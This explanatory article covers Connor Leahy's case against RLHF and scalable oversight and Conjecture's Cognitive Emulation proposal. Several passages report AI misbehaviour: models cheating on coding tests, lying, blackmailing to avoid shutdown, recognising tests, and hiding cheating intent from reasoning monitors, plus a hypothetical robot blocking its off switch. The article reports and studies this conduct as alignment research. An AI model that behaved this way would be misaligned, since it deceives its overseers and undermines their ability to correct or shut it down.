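# Connor Leahy's critique of alignment research and his case for Cognitive Emulation

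## Connor Leahy, Conjecture and the 2023 interviews

Connor Leahy is a German-American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and led it until 2026, according to the podcast Modern CTO. In early 2023 he argued that the leading approaches to making advanced AI safe did not address the hard part of the problem. Conjecture had just proposed an alternative, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which means building AI from parts that people understand and that solve problems the way a person would. Leahy discussed his critique and the proposal in interviews with Gus Docker, then host of the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies.

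### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy became known for his work on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he tried to rebuild GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model. He announced success too early, and later acknowledged that faulty measurements had made his copy seem better than it was. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteers who trained large models and released them for anyone to use. He also had a day job at the AI company Aleph Alpha, as the host mentions in The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Artificial Intelligence*.

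EleutherAI's members wanted researchers outside the big companies, including safety researchers, to have large models to study. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, which it believed was the largest openly available model of its type. But volunteers seldom wanted to spend their evenings fixing bugs or collecting data, which frustrated Leahy and was one of his reasons for starting a company. In EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, the group's later leaders recall that all the previous founders left to do full-time alignment research at Conjecture and OpenAI.

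Leahy founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour in late 2021. In a retrospective published on 23 November, Conjecture (2022) dated its formation to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. Conjecture (2022) announced the company publicly on 8 April and named among its investors former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company raised about $10 million, most of it commercial investment.

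Conjecture was unusual at the time because it was an AI safety group backed by venture capital, while many such groups relied on donations. The founders reasoned that a for-profit company selling products could bring in money quickly and still leave them free to expand their research. Some of the staff therefore had to build products, including Verbalize, a transcription tool that Conjecture released in early 2023.

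Conjecture pursued other research before CoEm. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* (2022) lists three initial directions: new ways of thinking about large language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and "scalable mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out what large trained networks compute internally. Interpretability became a particular focus. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) reports the Conjecture team's discussions with researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. The founders did not oversell this first period. Ben Pace, a reader of the retrospective by Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), thanked them for distinguishing the work they had shipped from their progress on alignment.

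Three months later the company changed course. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (25 February 2023) presented CoEm as its "new primary safety proposal and research direction". The aim was to build AI whose abilities people could limit and predict in advance, as a step towards a full solution. Conjecture withheld most of the technical detail, saying that other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems possible. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change.

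### The conversations with Gus Docker

Docker first spoke with Leahy that winter. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), released on 19 January, covers how to define human-level AI, what separates people from chimpanzees, and whether the usual tests of AI progress measure anything useful. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023), released on 26 January, is about slowing AI down, regulation, and whether safety research belongs in for-profit companies. Future of Life Institute also released a lightning round on subjects from aliens to education.

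The public mood shifted in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model well ahead of its predecessors, and later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. When Leahy returned in April, he was speaking on the institute's podcast to an audience that had just seen a large jump in AI ability.

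The first April conversation, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), appeared on 13 April and ran for more than two and a half hours. It began with GPT-4 and moved on to "magic" in machine learning (Conjecture's word for computation that works although nobody understands how), then CoEm, the demand for human-like AI, and the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The second, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023), followed on 20 April. Docker asked Leahy about the competing laboratories and then about the main research agendas one at a time. They discussed CoEm for about a minute and a half near the end, and Docker referred listeners to the earlier episode for more.

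The podcast host Zencastr published a full machine-generated transcript of the 20 April episode. It has no speaker labels and mangles names (Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, appears at one point as "Parker Stiano"), but the argument is easy to follow. The Institute's page for the 13 April episode has a short description and timestamps but no transcript. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript for both that episode and its 19 May rebroadcast on The Cognitive Revolution, though its public listing for the original shows only the episode description. The 13 April episode, the longest spoken account of CoEm, is therefore harder to quote, and the February post is a better guide to what Conjecture was proposing.

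In the 20 April Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy said OpenAI was clearly ahead and thought Anthropic might already have passed DeepMind. If nothing changed, he saw a roughly 70 to 80% chance that one of those three would be the first to build AI that transforms or ends the world. He expected human extinction on the current path, but insisted that people had chosen that path and could choose another. He said people would not accept even a moratorium on training models larger than GPT-4, which he considered the easiest restriction to impose and monitor because so few organisations could train such models.

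### Why nobody can read a neural network

Much of Leahy's case depends on how engineers make modern AI systems. People write the instructions in an ordinary program, so if a payroll program pays someone twice, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Modern AI has no such lines. A later Future of Life Institute episode with Leahy has a segment titled "AI is grown, not written", which is a fair summary of the process.

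A neural network is a long calculation. It turns an input, such as the words of a question, into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters or weights, adds the results, and repeats this through many layers. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. The weights determine the output, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them, too many for engineers to set by hand.

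Training picks them instead. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are nonsense. A training program feeds in a stretch of real text, for example "The capital of France is", and looks at the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. From this it computes a penalty, the loss, which for a single word is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which states for each weight how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program nudges every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

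new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Whatever the network needs to predict well ends up spread across billions of weights, in a form that no person designed. Nobody enters the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a rule of grammar, or a method for adding two numbers.

Developers can print out every one of those weights and every multiplication behind a given answer. The list of several billion multiplications is a complete record of how the network produced a sentence, but developers cannot translate it into reasons that a person could assess. Asking the model does not solve this, because it composes its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation need not match the calculation behind the first answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that people outside the field are often surprised and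 alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own models work, and that these people are right to be concerned.

Leahy did not regard this opacity as permanent. On 20 April he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that a "black box" is black only relative to an observer, and that someone with good enough theory and tools could understand the same network. His complaint was about the present state of knowledge, which also limits what developers can foresee. Researchers had found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. In the January Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy objected that the curve predicts only the loss and is little help in predicting what a model will be able to do. He said some abilities stay near zero and then appear quickly once a model reaches a certain size, and no theory predicted that size for any particular ability.

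### The terms of the argument

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people intend, including in situations it was not trained on. If a company asks a coding system to make a program pass its tests and the system deletes the tests that fail, it has met the literal request but not done what the company intended. Some people also use the word for a chatbot's politeness. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker asked whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies, was less aligned than ChatGPT. Leahy allowed that this was a legitimate way to use the word, but he cared about whether a system far more capable than either would still be safe.

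*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not qualify because it excels at only one task. Leahy set a higher standard in one respect when he told the Future of Life Institute podcast in January that AGI is "AI that has the thing that humans have that chimps don't", and that such a system, given the protein problem, would invent AlphaFold. He also had a looser definition, a system that can learn any task to human level with reasonable effort, and he enjoyed arguing that GPT-3 already met it. These definitions differ so much that a claim about when AGI will arrive means little unless the speaker specifies which one they are using.

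*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to get high scores from that network. If raters keep preferring a plain explanation of a tax form to a rambling one, the model becomes more likely to write plain explanations. OpenAI used the method to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. The raters judge what the model writes, and training changes the weights in whatever way raises the score.

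*Mechanistic interpretability* is research into the computations a trained neural network performs internally. For example, given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small version of GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Researchers at Redwood Research traced this output to a set of components, some of which detect that "John" occurs twice while others copy the remaining name. Explaining that one word from a small model took a research project. The larger hope, as the host Daniel Filan described it on the podcast AXRP (2023), is to learn enough about a new model's internal computations to judge whether to release it.

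*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge alone. Nobody can carefully read a hundred thousand lines of new code in an afternoon, but if a second AI points to one line and explains how an attacker could exploit it, a competent programmer can check that line in minutes. The programmer has no comparable way to notice a flaw that the second AI leaves out. Docker raised a similar idea on 20 April, asking whether AIs that give feedback on other AIs might take RLHF further.

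## Leahy's case against prevailing alignment research, and the replies

On 20 April Docker asked whether RLHF could produce systems that were at least somewhat safe. "There's no chance of this paradigm working," Leahy told the Future of Life Institute podcast. He had related doubts about most other approaches, and they rest on one argument:

1. A model that behaves well in the situations people have tested may behave differently once it is more capable and meets situations they have not tested.
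2. Nobody can look inside the network and check what it will do there.
3. The usual methods find faults in what a model does and train it until those faults stop appearing.
4. So these methods give no guarantee about a much more capable system.

The conclusion is fairly modest, because a system without a safety guarantee may still be safe. Leahy allowed that what a model learns from RLHF might carry over to new situations. He needed two further assumptions to expect disaster.

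He took the first from computer security, where engineers treat a system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A small hole in a wall may not matter if intruders probe at random, but it matters a great deal if a skilled intruder is looking for it. Docker objected that companies suffer data leaks all the time and survive. Leahy said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that they survive because the hacked systems were never capable of killing everyone.

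He also assumed that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would come into conflict with people. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he imagined a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. If its owner reaches for the off switch, the robot stops them because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether an intelligent machine would realise what its owner meant. Leahy answered that understanding was the easy part. ChatGPT could explain well what its makers intended, but a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its training) could still make it do something else.

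Docker also asked what would count as evidence against him. Leahy said he would want to see a model that nobody on the internet could prompt into saying something OpenAI did not want it to say. A single failure would be enough to fail the test, because a technique fit for a superintelligence should work completely on something much weaker. The test is harsh, but people can run it. Developers had not passed it by March 2026, when Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still listed resistance to deliberate attacks as an unsolved problem.

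### RLHF and what its inventor claimed for it

Raters see only what a model writes, so Leahy thinks their feedback leaves far too much uncertainty about what the model learns. Suppose a chatbot threatens a user and a rater marks the reply down. The model may learn not to threaten people, but it may also learn not to get caught threatening people, to use fewer full stops, or to avoid the word "green". Leahy told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he expected the model to learn a mixture of many such lessons, and compared the process to clicker-training an alien.

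In his best-known illustration, which he described in Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to AI Alignment and Safety*, Conjecture asked two GPT models for a random number. One spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the other put almost all of it on two numbers. Conjecture at first attributed this to RLHF, but Leahy acknowledged in the same interview that, by OpenAI's account, the second model had not been trained with RLHF. The example shows that training can produce behavior nobody intended, but it is not evidence about RLHF in particular.

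Leahy guessed that Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF, would not call it a solution to alignment, and he was right. Christiano has written that he expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and because an AI might turn on them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to build the simple version first so that researchers could study real failures. Several of his more ambitious schemes, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, also need RLHF's methods for learning from expensive human judgements.

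Christiano rejected the charge that RLHF covers up problems, arguing that developers can still train models without it, or train one under a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. Other critics said that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so sped up the AI race. One reader compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the public would have discovered what language models could do by the time of GPT-4 anyway, and that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

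Leahy and Christiano largely agree about what RLHF cannot do, but disagree about whether building it was progress. Leahy compared it to moving a password file two folders deeper and calling that security, whereas even bad encryption would at least be an attempt at the right problem. The comparison is unfair if RLHF leads to better methods, and scalable oversight is the obvious place to look for evidence of this.

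### Scalable oversight

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence in 2023, also expected RLHF to fail eventually. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, recorded that summer, he said it "just won't scale" because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He proposed giving human supervisors AI assistants, relying on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it, just as choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. A person with an assistant can supervise an AI on a harder task than the person could alone, and that AI can then help supervise the next one.

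When Docker raised this idea in April, Leahy asked where the safety was supposed to come from. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that people could keep moving the difficulty around until they no longer noticed it. Cryptographers say that anyone can invent a code too complicated for its inventor to break, and he thought the same was true of alignment schemes.

Leike's answer to this kind of doubt was to measure how well the assistants do. Take a sound piece of code and plant a subtle bug in a copy. Train a model to tell the two versions apart and record its accuracy. Then ask the model for a written critique of the flawed version and record how often it mentions the bug. Leike's team compared the two figures:

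discriminator–critique gap = accuracy at telling the versions apart − accuracy of the written critiques

A hypothetical model that scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second has a gap of 30 points, which means it can detect many flaws that its critiques leave out. A small gap is more reassuring because if a copy of the model planted a bug, the critic would probably report it.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that people might end up training critics whose criticisms merely sound right to them. Leike called this a valid concern and suggested training a deliberately deceptive model to see whether the oversight caught it. He still gave some version of his plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He was optimistic partly because he had chosen a nearer target, an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research, which would then work on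 the harder problem. Leahy's argument has less force against that first system, because experts could follow most of what it did, but it applies again to the successors the system helps build.

### Reading the network

Leahy was less critical of mechanistic interpretability, which directly addresses his second premise. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he recommended it to anyone who wanted to work on safety and did not know where to start. He thought it would not solve alignment by itself but might supply tools for building an aligned system. His main reservation was that he did not expect it to be ready soon enough. He did not expect CoEm, his own alternative, to be ready in time either, whereas he expected RLHF never to work.

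Leike considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, which he thought researchers might solve from behaviour alone. On AXRP he also gave the usual reason why interpretability is hard, which is that each neuron (a small computing unit in a network) seemed to help represent many concepts, while each concept was spread over many neurons. Researchers had therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate the neurons' activity into cleaner pieces.

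That reason looks weaker now. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a large class of neurons in language models gives as sparse a description as the autoencoders do. They then used the neurons directly to trace which components cause a given output. Reading a network now seems more feasible than it did in 2023. But Leahy wanted to know what a model would do in a situation nobody had tried. Knowing what each neuron usually responds to is only a start, because researchers would also have to understand how huge numbers of neurons act together in that situation.

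### Yudkowsky and Christiano

When Docker grouped Christiano's research with Eliezer Yudkowsky's on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leahy said both men would scream. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tried to work out mathematically what an agent is and how an AI could prove that its successors would be aligned. Christiano, at the Alignment Research Center, was looking for ways to extract what a system has learned about the world, even if it is deceptive. Leahy warned that his summary of both approaches was a straw man.

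The argument against RLHF does not apply to MIRI's or Christiano's work. MIRI hoped to replace neural networks with something easier to align, and Christiano was trying to get past a network's outputs to the information behind them. Leahy objected on practical grounds. He thought Christiano's problem was too hard, though he admitted that Christiano tended to have good replies to his objections. MIRI's technical bets had not worked out, but he admired the research and said he would probably do something similar if he had 50 years, which he did not think he had. CoEm was a compromise, as close to MIRI's formal approach as he thought practical.

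Christiano had already defended AI supervision against Conjecture at length. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records his written exchange with Gabriel Alfour on 11 December 2022. Alfour worried that safety methods would work in the laboratory but fail in the world because AI systems would change in unforeseen ways. For instance, a system with internet access might store notes online, where interpretability tools that examine only the weights would miss them. Christiano thought researchers could study most such changes early. He thought they could almost certainly reproduce an AI cheating to get its reward, and that if deceptive AI turned out to be a real problem, they had a better than even chance of studying it in advance too.

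Alfour then offered a thought experiment. A human with an AI supervisor can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning AI learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planning AI then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, which the human and the supervisor approve because they cannot judge plans that reach that far.

Christiano said the "magic" was in the unexplained step where the planner gains its new ability. In his scheme the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever improves one should be available to the other. He repeatedly asked for a mechanism that would help only the planner. Alfour suggested the planner would learn new tricks by acting in the real world, but Christiano saw no reason the supervisor could not use those tricks to understand the plans.

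Alfour had more success with a different worry, that a well-supervised AI might become part of a larger system of tools and other AIs that nobody had aligned as a whole. Christiano agreed that even an AI with pencil and paper can do reasoning that does not occur inside the network. According to *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, such a system could disempower everyone without representing that fact anywhere inside the AI. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF, adversarial training and interpretability would not help much with this.

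### The debate with Rohin Shah

Leahy had his own written debate that month with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, and it was published in May 2023. They started with the *sharp left turn*, a rapid gain in an AI's general abilities after which its earlier good behaviour no longer holds. Leahy disliked the term because it suggested a scheming machine, and he did not think malice was necessary for this to happen.

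Leahy's version starts from the observation that skills tend to carry over to new situations. An AI that can drive many kinds of red car can probably drive a blue one. He saw no reason to expect the same of goals. People might train an AI to make them happy and see nothing wrong while it is weak. They might find out that it had learned a distorted version of what they wanted only once it is powerful enough to connect everyone to "super heroin". Shah accepted most of this and agreed that goals could go wrong in this way, but not that they definitely would.

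Shah then asked why the turn would be sharp. Leahy first answered that nobody could rule it out, and that this was reason enough to worry about a catastrophe. He also pointed out that people went from farming to spaceflight in a very short time, with brains built much like those of chimpanzees. He credited larger brains, language and culture, and better methods of reasoning, and argued that AI could improve in all three without the biological limits. He expected several jumps, each starting when a system became intelligent enough to use a new way of improving itself. Shah agreed that intelligence helps a system become more intelligent, and expected a runaway process at some point.

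The moderator, Akash Wasil, asked how likely AI was to get out of control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90%, and Shah said it was less likely than not. Wasil remarked that they had agreed on a lot but still gave very different numbers.

Shah had already explained most of the difference. He asked whether people could "keep up" with AI, meaning that someone could verify, perhaps with a lot of effort, that a given decision by an AI was good. He thought people might manage this until AI systems pursued goals about as consistently as humans do. By then, close supervision could have given the systems roughly the right motives. When such a system improved itself, people could be about as hopeful as they would be about a careful human in the same position.

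Leahy disagreed at each step. He said a system with GPT-4's computing power and a human's coherence might already be AGI, and by then it would be too late. He also said nobody could check the huge volume of text that GPT-3 was already producing. Shah suggested that other AIs could pick out the cases that needed human attention, but Leahy asked why anyone should trust those AIs. He also didn't trust the careful human, since nobody has seen what happens to a person with a thousand times more computing power. Shah said a careful person would refuse to have so many neurons added, and Leahy replied, "But this is how we currently build ML systems!"

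They next argued about warning time. Leahy asked about a model whose behaviour changes after a small upgrade without anyone intending it. Shah found it implausible that such a model would also take over the world. He expected at least a year between systems that pursue goals as coherently as people do and a system that could take over. Leahy thought the gap could be shorter, and that even a year would be frightening if alignment had not already made great progress.

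Shah hoped that before that year people would develop better oversight tools, train teams to use them, notice coherence emerging, and correct the AI each time it did something they did not want. Leahy said this amounted to "in worlds where we develop the tools to solve alignment, we solve alignment". Shah expected the tools because people were trying to build them. Leahy answered that at most about 200 people were working on the problem, and that they were struggling with easier versions of it. He had a point, because Shah had described a plausible future without showing that researchers were on course for it. But Leahy had not shown that they would fail, and being unable to rule something out is weak support for a figure as high as 90%.

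Leahy and Shah disagreed most clearly over Leahy's hypothetical language model that sometimes says "lilac" when it should say "violet". Leahy said that detecting this fault does not tell anyone how to fix it. Shah asked whether he had tried fine-tuning, which means training the model further on correct examples. Leahy wanted a technique that would ensure the right word even in cases nobody checked. He said a model trained to summarise documents might still fail bizarrely on 17th-century Bulgarian literature, and the people who trained it would find out only when a Bulgarian customer tried it.

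Shah did not think present-day models had to meet that standard. He wanted to know whether developers could fix a model that behaved badly when it had the knowledge to do better. He argued that if people keep catching bad behaviour, training may most easily produce a model that is motivated to behave well. Leahy thought it might just as easily produce one that only appears to be. The central question is therefore whether people can supervise AI closely until it is as coherent as a human. Leahy would not have been satisfied even if they could, because he doubted that a system's behaviour reveals much about its motives.

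### The evidence by 2026

Shah's position has held up well on today's models. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in *Alignment is not solved*. Earlier models had worried him because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this last kind of behaviour, and the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Scores also improved markedly over six months of 2025 on Anthropic's main test, in which one AI tempts a model into misbehaving and another judges the result.

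A model might do well on such a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the final model was both less aware of being tested and better behaved. That is some evidence against a merely superficial fix, though far short of the guarantee Leahy wanted for his lilac example. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

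Leike left open the question that divided Shah and Leahy. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced. He said that researchers had not yet solved how to align systems whose work people cannot follow, and that his team had made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer. A reader added that human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may share blind spots, which would make it harder to supervise AI with AI.

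According to Windows on Theory, by March 2026 models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater abilities. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three threats of catastrophe, alongside automated research and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The good record of recent models does not refute Leahy's first premise, because that record comes from systems whose work people can still check.

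It is uncertain how long people will be able to check it. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that AI had begun to automate AI research. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, whereas people had written most of it by hand at the start of 2025. He warned that abilities might now improve much faster and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence, a worry close to Leahy's about warning time. But he expected AI to become a human-level alignment researcher through many small improvements, so developers could adapt their safeguards along the way, much as Shah had hoped. Leahy's sharp left turn also requires good behaviour to break down as abilities grow, but during 2025 Anthropic's models became both more capable and better behaved.

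## How Cognitive Emulation is meant to work

RLHF and scalable oversight both start with a powerful network and try to make it behave as intended. CoEm would instead restrict what people build. In its February 2023 post, Conjecture used chess to explain that a system should play well for the same reasons a strong human player does. A program can beat every human player with a method no human uses, but its makers then have little idea what else that method can do. If a program reasons as people do, its makers can draw on what they already know about people.

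Conjecture combined five ideas in its Cognitive Emulation proposal. It did not claim to have invented them, and credited similar proposals to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research group Ought, among others.

### The five elements

CoEm would emulate human thought processes rather than the brain. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain. People might trust such a copy because they trusted the person and the copying process, but its workings would be as obscure as the brain's. Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they understood how it worked. Under its plan, a piece of reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what a human mind would logically do and nothing else happened unnoticed.

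The second element is to minimise Magic and record where each remaining piece is and why it is there. AI developers usually gain new abilities by adding Magic. Conjecture expected many useful functions to need some, and it counted much of human intuition as Magic too.

Conjecture's model for Cognitive Emulation was the programming language Rust, which normally refuses to compile code that might read or overwrite memory it should not touch. A programmer who needs to take that risk must put the code in a block marked "unsafe". If the program later corrupts its memory, the programmer knows to look there first, though the label does not make the code any safer. The comparison makes the goal clear but not how to reach it. Rust has a compiler that checks everything outside the marked blocks, and Conjecture did not describe anything that would do the same for reasoning. *Questions about Conjecure’s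 CoEm proposal* describes this as the heart of the post and asks for far more detail.

If developers understand the parts, they should be able to predict what the whole system can do and set limits on it before they switch it on. Conjecture contrasted this with GPT-3, whose users were still discovering new abilities long after its release. With a model like that, nobody can tell in advance when a new version will become dangerous.

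Conjecture wanted to set the limit at roughly human ability, because laws and institutions are already built around that level. For example, an audit works partly because one dishonest bookkeeper can forge only so many invoices in a week. Conjecture argued that people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and how badly it tends to fail elsewhere. It did not claim that people are naturally good, or that human thinking would hold up through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

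Finally, people must be able to redirect the system to new tasks. Humans can be redirected to a degree. Scientists design new experiments, employees do what they are paid to do, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, put huge effort into lowering an arbitrary number. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally from human-like thinking, and thought developers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. That is a guess, and the examples do not support it well, since employees want the money and speedrunners want the record.

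Conjecture also proposed a test. CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any scheme that relies on people, without breaking the scheme or greatly changing how it behaves. Suppose a hospital has a second pharmacist check every prescription. A CoEm system in that job should catch the sort of mistake a pharmacist catches and miss only the sort a pharmacist might miss. Conjecture thought a project that failed the test was probably building "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

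In June 2023 Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he expected CoEm systems to be superhuman in some respects, since they would not sleep or have emotional problems. He withdrew his phrase "no smarter than a human" after the host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that even a 1990s chess computer was superhuman at chess. Leahy preferred to say that a CoEm system solves problems the way humans do.

Conjecture accepted that this would be a slower way to reach AGI and used chess to illustrate why. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a great deal of custom work by people, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger with what is in some ways a simpler design.

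### A program that comes with its reasons

Leahy's clearest example, which he gave to Clearer Thinking, is of someone who cannot code asking GPT-4 to write a program. The code may do what the user wanted, do something else, or contain something malicious, and the user has no way to tell. Leahy said that if an alien turned up with GPT-17 and the model wrote a program, the user should not run it.

The user can ask GPT-4 to explain the code. But Leahy said that if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, GPT-4 will often give a completely different, equally plausible one. He argued that the model has no access to its own workings and so does not know why it wrote the code.

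A finished CoEm system would return the program together with a reasoning trace, a record of the steps that actually produced it. The user could "double-click" on any step to see the evidence and logic behind it. If the program were meant to delete duplicate photos, for example, the trace might include a decision to compare the files' contents rather than their names. The user could open that step and find the reason, which is that cameras reuse names, so two different photos can both be called IMG_0001. Someone who has never programmed could judge that reason. The user could also notice that no step covers what happens to the deleted photos, and ask about that before running the program.

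Leahy stressed that he was describing "systems, not models". A CoEm system would be software in which neural networks are only some of the parts. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), Conjecture said it would use language models "sparingly", train them for specific tasks, and build up a library of small tools that each do one human-level job. A person would stay involved while the system assembled a new tool for each new task.

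Conjecture never published a full design, but *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* suggests how one part might work. One language model plans the work, and its makers deliberately do not train it on code. When it needs software, it has to write a specification in plain English, and a human or a second model builds the software from that. If the builder sees only the specification, anyone can read what the builder worked from. This could make a trace causal, but only for what passes between the parts. The reader still cannot see why the planning model wrote that specification.

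### What a model's own explanation is worth

CoEm would add much less if ordinary models could already report their reasoning accurately. Leahy claims that they cannot, and later research supports much of that claim.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school (adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens), which is a correct way to add but not what the network did.

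Leahy's claim is too strong for the many newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the written reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a model had clearly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

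Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

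That policy makes sense only if the reasoning is worth reading, and most researchers think it is. David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told Persuasion that written reasoning is "not totally faithful" to what happens inside the model but is "definitely worth auditing". That is not enough for Leahy's purposes, because a reasoning trace is supposed to let a user rule out hidden steps, and a user can't do that with a model that mentions a hint only a quarter of the time.

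### The argument from human science

Leahy argued that a complete trace is possible even for something very complicated, because people already make such things this way. He told Clearer Thinking that he did not really know how his own computer worked, but that an unbroken chain of human reasoning explained it. For the computer to exist, tens of thousands of people at Apple, the chipmaker TSMC, the manufacturer Foxconn and elsewhere had to explain their parts to one another. With enough time and cooperation, he said, he could ask an Apple engineer for the processor's blueprint, read a book on transistor physics and check the operating system's source code, and he would find no step beyond human understanding.

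Leahy did not think science has to advance by steps that people can teach each other. A species whose children inherited all their parents' memories might make enormous leaps that nobody could teach to an outsider. He expected neural networks to learn to make such leaps unless people built them not to. He cited human science as an "existence proof" that intelligence can reach a human level without these leaps.

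Greenberg objected that scientists often follow a hunch they cannot explain. Others can check the work only later, when the scientists run an experiment and defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He called intuition "horrifically complicated" and thought reproducing it cleanly might take 50 years of research. Until then, a CoEm system would get its intuition from language models, which he thought captured most of what mattered.

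But he also thought people overrate intuition because they like stories about lone geniuses. Most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and inside institutions. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and have to write down any sum with more than a few digits. Whatever a scientist thinks has to be put into language before anyone else can use it, and language can carry very little information at a time. So the method people use to do science together must be fairly simple, and Leahy thought software could copy it. He said he was not certain this would work.

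The argument shows more convincingly that people can check finished work than that they can follow how someone found it. The engineer can explain why the processor works without being able to say where the idea for it came from. For the photo program, an explanation of why it works may be all the user needs. Not knowing where an idea came from matters more when a CoEm system chooses which research to pursue, because the choice may come from the language model standing in for intuition. People also have much less experience with a language model's hunches than with human ones.

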